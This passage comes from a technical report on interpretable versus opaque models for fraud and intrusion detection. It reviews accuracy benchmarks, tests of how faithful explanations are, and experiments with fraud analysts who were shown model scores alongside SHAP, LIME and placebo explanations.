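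Readable models compare better on the size of the gaps than on the number of datasets each type won. Most gaps were small, a few were very large, and on a few datasets the readable model was well ahead. The researchers also tested a simpler method related to the grey-box ensemble, training readable surrogates of the best opaque model. This raised scores slightly on average, and the improvement came from the datasets where the opaque model had been ahead. A bank whose readable model trails an opaque one could try this at little expense.

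The limit of seven makes for a strict test, and the study did not include EBMs. More recent figures that do include them come from a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A model rated d points above another should beat it on a share of datasets equal to

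1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table gives ratings from October 2026, reproduced in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competing model. LightGBM is a widely used library for boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular, the overall leader, is a tabular foundation model. This is a large pretrained network that takes a table of labelled cases as input and predicts labels for new ones without further training. The last column shows the average reduction in error from replacing the model with the best method on each classification dataset.

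| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets | Possible error reduction, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% |

LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66% of classification datasets, the kind that fraud detection usually involves, and on 89% of regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity. Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM 98% of the time across all the datasets.

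However, a model can win often but by small margins. The last column implies that LightGBM's classification error was only about 3% lower than the EBM's. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, and so an error of 0.100, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.903 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.917. These are rough conversions from averages, but they suggest that using an EBM instead of boosted trees usually lowers AUC only slightly, while using one instead of the newest foundation models lowers it noticeably more.

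That second gap is new. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and co-authors wrote that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data. That was a fair description of EBMs and boosted trees, and largely still is. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on small datasets. By October 2026, foundation models held the first ten places on the full leaderboard, and they are as hard to interpret as other large networks.

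Part of the gap between the EBM and LightGBM comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM was rated 1,192, LightGBM 1,184 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree library, 1,209. LightGBM overtook the EBM only after the benchmark's software had tried 200 other settings and combined the best of them. A bank without the staff to tune its models might lose no accuracy by choosing an EBM. After tuning, the EBM also beat the random forest overall, 1,254 to 1,173, although people often cite random forests as the accurate but opaque alternative.

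Two features of the benchmark limit what a bank can infer from it. Most entries combine several copies of a model trained on different parts of the data, so the EBM entry is not one set of curves that an analyst could read. Averaging additive models in regression gives another additive model, though it may have more pairs, but averaging their probabilities in classification does not. Erickson and colleagues also left out data in which the order of events matters, as it does in fraud because criminals adapt. A bank should therefore train its candidates on older payments and compare them on newer ones.

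*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares readable models with one another, testing 16 methods for regression or classification on 216 datasets. In regression, EBMs had the best average rank, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Both stayed near the top when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes missing from the training data. In classification, EBMs led slightly, but the other methods were too close to rank reliably, except for one that consistently performed poorly. A fraud team that finds EBMs too complicated can therefore choose among several simpler models mainly by how well its analysts understand them.

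The same study gives a figure for the extra time that Crook and colleagues describe. A method that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much more compact trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, but it took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

The simplest course for an organisation with its own data is to measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a transparent model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to an additive model, and recording how much each step improves performance. Suppose an opaque model would catch 600 frauds a day in a queue of 1,000 alerts and an EBM would catch 590. If each missed fraud costs £100, using the EBM would cost the bank an extra £1,000 a day, and managers could decide whether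 its exact explanations are worth that much.

### How readable people find the models

Benchmarks measure only the accuracy side of the trade-off. Billa and colleagues counted nodes in trees and terms in linear models, but decided not to compare readability across different types of model because it depends on human judgement. The usual diagrams of the trade-off do make that comparison, placing linear models at the readable end, neural networks at the other end and everything else in a smooth line between them.

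Herm tested that ordering with users and found the three groups of explainability mentioned in the opening section. Moving to a more accurate algorithm within a group may therefore sacrifice little perceived explainability, while crossing into another group may sacrifice a lot for a small gain in accuracy. In a further experiment comparing post-hoc explanations of opaque models, users rated local explanations as the most explainable, but this is not evidence that those explanations are faithful.

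Ratings of this kind measure how explainable a model seems. In another of Herm's studies, "I Don't Get It, But It Seems Valid!", perceived explainability and comprehension usually went together, but not always. People might give high ratings to an EBM with 30 smooth-looking charts even if they could not use the charts to predict a single score, so an organisation should also ask its analysts to work out a few results from them.

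### Images, text and network traffic

The small accuracy gaps between simple and opaque models on tabular data depend on the columns already being meaningful. A simple model can use "new device" because someone decided to record it. Images, sound and text don't come with such columns, so the case for opaque models is much stronger there. INSEAD Knowledge generally urges companies to try simple models first, but accepts that a black box may be the only feasible option for tasks such as detecting faces or generating text.

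Rudin and co-authors reject this for images too, and cite half a dozen computer-vision methods that gain readability without losing accuracy. Those methods include concept-based networks, which still use an opaque network to recognise what is in the picture. Crook and colleagues are making a different comparison, between deep networks and simple models built on hand-made inputs. The evidence on both sides fits the conclusion that developers can often make the last step of an image classifier readable with little loss of accuracy, but that nobody has a competitive way to make the whole path from pixels to answer readable.

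With text, how much accuracy a transparent model loses depends on the task. A list of weighted words may be enough to sort routine reports by subject, and an analyst can read every weight. But a model that only counts words cannot distinguish "the group denied planning an attack" from "the group planned an attack, then denied it", because the difference lies in word order and grammar. Adding pairs of words would catch some of these cases, but the list would soon be too long for anyone to check.

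Security teams often summarise network traffic in a table that lists each connection's duration, the amount of data sent and the port used. An EBM can work on such a table as it does on payments, and the benchmark results are a reasonable guide. Those results have little bearing on a model that reads the raw bytes, because that problem is more like language processing.

The summary table can also leave out information needed to detect an attack. Malware may contact its operator every ten minutes, sending so little data that each connection looks ordinary. If an engineer adds a column for the regularity of the intervals, a readable model can detect the pattern and show the analyst why it was flagged, as Rudin recommends. Until someone thinks to add that column, only a model that takes the sequence of connections as input could detect it.

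## How closely do explanations match the model they explain?

An organisation that keeps an opaque model has to rely on post-hoc explanations, which can misdescribe the model even when the model's answer is right. How to check an explanation depends on its type. A surrogate is itself a model, so a tester can run both models on the same cases and compare the results. An attribution is a list of numbers for one case, so the tester changes the inputs and checks whether the model's score changes in line with those numbers.

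### Comparing a surrogate with the model

Suppose the vendor of the example fraud model gives the bank a simple formula that imitates it. If all eight possible payments count equally, the additive formula with the smallest squared error is the one that the EBM learned before it added pairs:

surrogate score = 0.40A + 0.30B + 0.05C

| New device (A) | Foreign address (B) | High amount (C) | Model | Surrogate |
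|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The simplest measure is label agreement, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model make the same decision. At the bank's threshold of 0.50, both flag the last two payments and no others, so they agree on all eight. Error is the gap between the two scores, which is 0.10 for every payment. R-squared (R²) compares the errors with how much the model's scores vary:

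R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared gaps between the model's scores and their average)

R² = 1 − 0.08 / 0.585 ≈ 0.86

An R² of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no better than giving every payment the average score. The surrogate also ranks the eight payments in the same order as the model.

The vendor could honestly advertise all these figures, but the surrogate still misrepresents the model. A foreign address always adds 0.30 in the surrogate, while in the model it adds 0.10 with a familiar device and 0.50 with a new one. The surrogate misses this interaction, so an analyst who learned from it would worry too much about a foreign address on a familiar device. Label agreement doesn't reveal this because the model and the surrogate score each payment on the same side of 0.50. At a threshold of 0.32, the surrogate would flag two payments that the model clears, and agreement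 would fall to six out of eight.

The ranking of surrogates can also depend on the measure. The small LIME-style formula for the alert, −0.30 + 0.60A + 0.50B + 0.05C, has the same average error of 0.10 over the eight payments. All of its error comes from the two most ordinary payments, which it scores 0.40 too low, and this lowers its R² to 0.45. Yet it agrees with the model on every label at both thresholds. The bank should therefore choose a measure that suits the surrogate's purpose, for example label agreement if it only needs to know which payments the tool will flag.

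Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. If the model flags one payment in a hundred, a surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it 99% of the time. A bank should ask for the agreement rate on flagged payments separately.

A surrogate can also match a model closely, with a high R², yet lose the model's accuracy advantage over simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found this in some linear surrogates fitted to neural networks that predict quantities. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

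### Deleting and inserting inputs

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their claimed importance and records how fast the score falls. An insertion test starts with an empty case and adds the inputs in the same order. As with Shapley values, "removing" an input means giving it a baseline value.

This example uses the alert scored 0.85 and, again, the all-zero baseline. Removing the device, then the address, then the amount lowers the score to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, an average of 0.17. The reverse order gives 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, an average of 0.40. A lower average is better, so the first ranking correctly does better on this test.

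However, it checks only the ranking. The Shapley values (0.40, 0.30 and 0.05) and the LIME coefficients (0.60, 0.50 and 0.05) get the same result. So would 0.70, 0.04 and 0.01, even though an analyst would conclude from them that the address hardly matters.

Two related measures test a fixed number of top inputs. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output or performance drops after removing those inputs, and sufficiency is how much remains after keeping only them. Suppose an explanation of the alert names only the new device. Removing the device lowers the score by 0.60, so the explanation seems nearly complete. But keeping only the device gives a score of 0.30, far below the original 0.85. Together, the two results show that the device needs something else to have its full effect.

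All these tests depend on the baseline. With the new-device baseline from the earlier comparison of attribution methods, removing the device changes nothing. The order that did best before now averages 0.50, and the best order is address, amount, device, at 0.32. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem on a large scale. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the ranking changed substantially with how the deletion test blanked out pixels, for example with zeros, averages or random noise. They also proved that the best method can change with the baseline even for a linear model.

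Insertion rankings were steadier, but because of a flaw in the test, which mostly measured how quickly a method made the image resemble the classifier's training data. An insertion test begins with an almost blank image, unlike anything in that data, and 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still highly unnatural.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing inputs, using five datasets, including one of real financial transactions. No version was best on every measure. An all-zero baseline did best on deletion, while a version that chose its background cases by their model outputs did best on insertion but was the least stable. Good results on these measures also did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

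### A test on intrusion alerts

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, tested explanations on data much closer to an analyst's work. Their neural network sorted alerts from the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology into important and irrelevant, and classified more than 99% of test alerts correctly. They explained 2,000 alerts with LIME, SHAP and two methods designed for neural networks: Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual case, and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input.

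The main measure was faithfulness correlation. The tester repeatedly picks a random set of inputs, replaces them with baseline values, and checks whether sets with larger total attributions cause larger changes in the output. Another measure, monotonicity, is meant to check whether adding inputs in order of importance has a consistent effect.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity | Match with analysts' fields |
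|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT came first on all three measures, which is useful evidence for a team with a similar network. The other results are harder to interpret. Integrated Gradients came last on correlation but second on monotonicity, although both are meant to measure faithfulness. Correlation also ignores scale, so attributions ten times too large would score the same.

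The last column compares each method's top inputs with five fields that the centre's analysts considered important. Kalakoti and colleagues treat a match as a sign of reliability, but it shows only that an explanation is plausible to experts. If the network had learned to rely on an irrelevant field, a faithful explanation that included that field would score lower than an unfaithful one that listed only the analysts' five fields.

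### Stability and randomisation checks

Stability tests measure whether similar cases get similar explanations. One common measure, maximum sensitivity, is the largest difference between a case's explanation and those of close neighbours with the same prediction. In the Tallinn test, it was 0.0008 for DeepLIFT, 0.02 for SHAP, 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and 0.36 for LIME.

An explanation can be stable but useless, as it would be if a tool displayed "high amount" beside every alert. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful. Some instability is also correct, because a small change to an input can move a case to a different branch of a decision tree and change the actual basis for the model's output.

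A tester also needs to know how much an explanation changes when nothing else does. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and then kept it fixed. The software divided ages into three, five or ten bands, drawn in two different ways, and rounded each person's age to the middle of its band before passing it to the forest. Patel explained the forest's results for the same 120 people using both exact and rounded ages, and repeated each explanation to measure its random variation.

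Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94%, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it normally would between runs. LIME's attributions changed by more than their random variation in only two of the six settings, mainly because LIME varied much more from run to run. Without the repeated runs, a reader could have mistaken this variation for an effect of rounding. The order of the inputs barely changed for either method, so an analyst who looked only at the top three would have noticed little.

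These changes do not prove that SHAP was unfaithful. Patel shows that, for SHAP, rounding the ages is mathematically the same as explaining the original forest for a person with the rounded age, compared with background cases whose ages are also rounded. The forest did receive different information, so a bank should record how it prepared the data along with the explanation. LIME's local R² stayed almost the same, so nobody could have told from a fidelity figure on the screen that the attributions had changed.

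Stability also depends on the type of model. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) took 30 samples of 200 test transactions from a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions and compared the SHAP importance rankings from each. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, XGBoost scored 0.99, while an LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences, scored 0.50. Uddin and Aziz conclude that the XGBoost explanations are suitable for regulatory records.

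Stability alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Uddin and Aziz criticise the LSTM explanations because the model performed no better than chance, scoring 0.49, when it kept only the top five inputs. XGBoost scored 0.50 on the same test. With ten inputs, the LSTM scored slightly below zero, which is impossible for the performance measure named in the table, so these faithfulness results are hard to rely on. The stability test also compared overall rankings, not explanations of individual alerts.

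Randomisation checks can expose explanations that have little to do with the model. The tester gradually scrambles the model's learned parameters, or retrains the model on random labels, then generates a new explanation, which should differ from the first. Picard and colleagues describe how such checks identified image-explanation methods whose results depended only on the picture. In the fraud example, swapping the separate effects of the device and the address would change their Shapley values from 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.40. A screen that always listed the device first with 0.40 would fail the check.

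Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. A program that reversed the sign of every Shapley value would pass, because its output would still change with the model. But it would show every input that raised suspicion as lowering it.

### When explanation methods disagree

If no single test is decisive, analysts may want to run several explanation methods and trust them when they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all said the raw numbers were not comparable between methods, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

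The researchers turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared inputs that hold the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement counts only those with the same direction of effect. For the fraud alert, the LIME-style coefficients and the Shapley values agree perfectly on all three measures. TreeInterpreter, with the tree that tests the device first, credits 0.20 to the device and 0.25 to the address, so it has full feature agreement with the Shapley values on the top two inputs but zero rank agreement.

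Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposing rankings in at least some cases. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with twenty inputs. On news text, where every word is an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both used the same large patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

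In a follow-up study, about two dozen practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but a method's popularity is not evidence that it is right about a particular case.

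Recent results vary widely, partly because the studies compare different things. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall. The two methods ranked those eight in only loosely similar orders, and with so few inputs the similarity could have been chance. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Uddin and Aziz found a rank correlation of 0.49 between two versions of SHAP explaining the same LSTM on 200 transactions, so even versions of the same method may not be interchangeable.

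*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) reports much better agreement for a cloud-security tool. SHAP and LIME gave the same top three inputs in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases. But the cases were synthetic and had only eight inputs. SHAP and LIME also explained different models, so the result doesn't test whether the two methods agree about the same model. It may instead show that both models had learned the pattern built into the synthetic data.

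*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates these two situations. If one method explains two models differently, both explanations may be right, since models can reach the same predictions in different ways. The three fraud rules that flag the same two payments at a threshold of 0.50 are a simple example.

Two explanations of a single model can also disagree without either being wrong, as with the LIME and Shapley numbers for the alert. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a conflict is informative only if both methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. It recommends first checking that they explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing how they treat missing inputs. A data scientist can do this once for each tool, but it isn't feasible for an analyst with a queue of alerts. The Lincoln Laboratory users who saw SHAP and LIME contradict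 each other were confused.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanation methods as a reason to look more closely, because it can occur where inputs interact or data are scarce. This is a sensible way to choose cases to investigate. But agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because two methods that fill in missing inputs in the same unrealistic way can make the same mistake.

### Explanations that make a model look harmless

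People can also create these mismatches on purpose. Researchers have shown that a model can discriminate against a group of people while LIME and SHAP give explanations that look harmless. Patel traces this to both methods testing the model on artificial cases. Those cases can be quite unlike real ones, so the model's behaviour on them may not show how it treats real people. *φ-Table* also notes that people can manipulate explanations without changing the model's predictions.

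An explanation can mislead even if no one built the model to deceive. Suppose customers complain that the bank penalises people who buy new phones. With the new-device baseline, the alert's Shapley value for the device is exactly zero, and a spokesperson could publish that figure as proof that the bank does not penalise them. The calculation would be correct, but a new phone still raises this payment's score from 0.25 to 0.85. Choosing how to round or group an input can have a similar effect. Patel cites a warning in earlier work on SHAP that this could make a discriminatory model appear neutral.

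An auditor who suspects a problem should therefore test the tool's decisions directly, by comparing how often it flags customers in different groups and how often those alerts turn out to be fraud for each group. Neither rate depends on an explanation method. When a vendor supplies attributions, the bank should choose the baseline and other settings before it sees the results, and keep them the same across reports.

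### How much detail is enough?

Critics of post-hoc methods, including Rudin, argue that a perfectly faithful explanation would have to be the model itself, making the original unnecessary, and that an explanation that leaves anything out will be wrong about some cases. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) adds that the explanation of a simplified model can differ from the explanation of the original by an arbitrarily large amount.

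The reply is that people rarely need to understand every case at once. Pedreschi and colleagues assume that even a complicated model often has a simple boundary between its decisions near any one case. They argue that a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably memorised its training data and would work poorly on new cases. The fraud alert fits their assumption, because a linear formula matches the model exactly for the alert and its three nearest neighbours.

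Explanations do not always match the model closely. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how well local explanations matched neural networks of increasing complexity, and the R² of ordinary linear LIME fell sharply as the networks became more complex. Whether a short local explanation is good enough depends on the tool and the task, so it needs to be measured for each tool. For example, "new device with a foreign address" is enough to explain why an alert is in the queue, but not its exact score.

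Designers can express the compromise as a formula. Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, give LIME's version, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a more general one. In simplified form, the designer looks for the surrogate that minimises

error + λ × complexity

where λ sets the price of extra detail. The table shows what that detail buys in the fraud example. Each rule list gives a payment the average model score of the group it belongs to.

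| Rule list | Lines | Average error | R² | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device: 0.575. Otherwise: 0.175 | 2 | 0.150 | 0.55 | – |
| New device and foreign address: 0.825. Otherwise: 0.225 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.92 | One more condition to read |
| New device and foreign address: 0.825. New device and domestic address: 0.325. Familiar device: 0.175 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.97 | About 1 second |
| One line for each combination of device and address | 4 | 0.025 | 0.99 | About 2 seconds |
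| One line for each payment | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | About 6 seconds |

If error is 1 − R² and complexity is the number of lines, a λ of 0.05 selects the three-line list, 0.01 selects the four-line list and 0.001 selects the eight-line list. The model does not determine which λ is right. The table also shows that the form of an explanation can matter more than its length. The second list has two lines but a higher R² than the additive formula, because it keeps the combination that the formula loses.

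The reading times are rough estimates from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants used rule lists to answer questions about which meals or medicines suited fictional aliens, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Of the 900 people recruited online, the analysis included the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the study's other conditions. Each extra line added about one second to the time taken for a correct answer, and each newly defined concept added about six seconds. Repeating a familiar term had no clear effect. Longer or more complicated lists did not measurably reduce accuracy, possibly because the instructions were to put accuracy before speed.

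People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions than when they used a name for it that was defined elsewhere, so an alert screen should probably show "new device and foreign address" instead of "takeover pattern". In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether a changed input would affect the answer than to predict the answer itself.

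Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand rather than deriving them from a model, so they measured only how much detail burdens readers, not how much it improves fidelity. Their rates would not hold for very long lists, but they give a sense of scale. A complete list for thirty yes/no inputs would have more than a billion lines and take about 34 years to read at one second a line.

A practical compromise is to show a short explanation and warn the analyst when it fits badly. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of cases with an acceptable fit and marking the areas where a global surrogate is unreliable. The software already has the model's score for every alert, so it can compare that score with the surrogate's before showing the explanation. If the bank set the limit for the difference at 0.05, the two-condition rule would pass for both payments that reach the queue,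 and the additive formula would trigger a warning on every payment.

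## What happened when fraud analysts were shown scores and explanations?

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps analysts decide, and researchers have rarely tested that with working analysts. In an early attempt, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), from Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank, had domain experts judge a model's alerts with and without SHAP explanations. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* reports that the explanations affected how the experts reasoned, but their performance did not differ significantly, and the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

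Two linked experiments then examined the question in much more depth. Both involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. In both, the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments to a large online retailer.

### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave analysts information in three stages to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score it explains. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter.

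The model was a random forest that the retailer already used. The retailer's system approved or declined most payments automatically and sent analysts the ones the model was least certain about. The researchers selected 1,300 of these payments so that half were fraudulent. The first two stages used 200 payments each, and the three explanation methods used 300 each. All three methods used the same display, so that only the content differed. The display listed the six inputs with the largest attributions in ordinary language, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

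| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

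Seeing the score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to roughly chance. This drop was significant only at the lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08). Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three explanations tested differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or time. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of six or eight.

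All three analysts also reviewed a shared subset, about an eighth of each sample, to test whether they reached the same decisions.

| What analysts saw | Average agreement between two analysts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 77% | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 63% | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 85% | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 69% | 0.30 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 64% | 0.15 |

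Fleiss' kappa adjusts for agreement by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The adjustment matters here because the analysts approved about 77% of payments. Two people who each approved 77% of payments at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). The 63% agreement with the score was therefore no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the shared subset was too small for these figures to be reliable.

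LIME's agreement may have been high because it kept giving the analysts much the same explanation. It used 34 of the 111 available inputs, and the most common one appeared in 89.7% of its explanations. TreeSHAP used 89 inputs and TreeInterpreter used 107. The methods also differed in the inputs they used to explain the same payments. On average, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six inputs, LIME and TreeSHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%.

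In a questionnaire, the analysts rated LIME significantly worse than the other two explanation methods at helping them decide faster, and they were slower with LIME than with TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers, although the analysts' accuracy with it was the lowest of the three.

### A closer copy of the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, suspected that differences between the first experiment and the analysts' real work had affected its results. They kept the same retailer, model and analysts, but used payments that were new to the analysts. Each condition had 500 payments, and the sample matched the real fraud rate among uncertain payments, about 15%. Analysts could escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

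Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One listed inputs picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address. If analysts did as well with placebos as with real explanations, the content of the real ones could not be helping them.

The researchers also changed the main measure. Accuracy counts a missed $10 fraud and a missed $1,000 fraud as the same mistake, and treats turning away an honest customer as equally bad. Percent dollar regret instead measures the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of the revenue the retailer would have earned if every decision had been right:

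percent dollar regret = 100 × (cost of honest payments declined + cost of frauds approved) / (full worth of all the honest payments)

The researchers estimated these amounts from past transactions and conversations with the analysts. An honest payment is worth four times its value, because the customer will probably spend another three times as much in future. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. Approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value, which covers the refund, lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

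Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst approves 8 frauds and declines 10 honest payments, the loss is 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200, a regret of 9.4%. Someone who approved everything would have a regret of 13.2%, but their accuracy of 85% would be higher than the accuracy in any condition of the experiment.

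| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
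| With random inputs | 9.0 | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7 | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time, the analysts were faster and significantly more accurate with the score, but regret barely changed, and the difference was not significant. They caught about the same share of frauds as before. They improved mostly by declining fewer honest payments, and wrongly declining a payment costs less than missing a fraud.

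The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalation, the researchers' estimate of how long a senior colleague's review takes. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with the data alone and 2.2% with the score. That difference of 3.7 percentage points, multiplied by 600 seconds, accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The score therefore saved time mainly by making analysts more willing to decide for themselves. A bank where escalations take less than ten minutes would save less time.

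Adding explanations cancelled part of that saving. Analysts took significantly longer with TreeSHAP (about 16 seconds) and TreeInterpreter (about 14 seconds) than with the score alone. They also took 6 seconds longer with LIME, but that difference could have been due to chance. No explanation significantly changed regret, accuracy or the escalation rate.

The share of frauds caught fell from 49% with the score to about 40% with explanations, which looks more worrying. This drop was not significant either, but with only about 75 frauds in each condition, the experiment could not rule out real harm. The share fell at least as far with the placebos, so the analysts may simply have become more lenient as the experiment went on.

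### Placebos and confidence

The analysts did about as well with random or irrelevant explanations as with real ones, but their opinions of the two were very different. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME, but not for TreeSHAP. LIME produced the most confidence but also the highest regret, although its regret was not significantly worse than with the score alone.

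With the placebos, the analysts' confidence dropped back to about where it was with the score alone. They also rated the information on the screen lower than when they had only the transaction data, even though all of that data was still there. So they could recognise a bad explanation, but this didn't measurably change their decisions. They may have been making little use of the good explanations.

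The explanations may also have contained little that analysts could use. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the analysts with random forests, trained to detect fraud from the same material the analysts had seen, with or without an explanation. Regret was 9.7% without an explanation, 10.3% with LIME, 8.1% with TreeSHAP and 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, and the margins of error overlapped. The test was small, and a different kind of model might have extracted more. But the result is not surprising, because an attribution contains no new facts about the customer.

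Martin and colleagues also asked the three analysts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much each input mattered for each reason to suspect or clear a payment. For fraudulent payments, the inputs in the explanations averaged between 2.05 and 2.21, meaning the analysts considered them only moderately important.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Neither experiment found that explanations made decisions significantly more accurate than the score alone did. On this question, the results differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment. They write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

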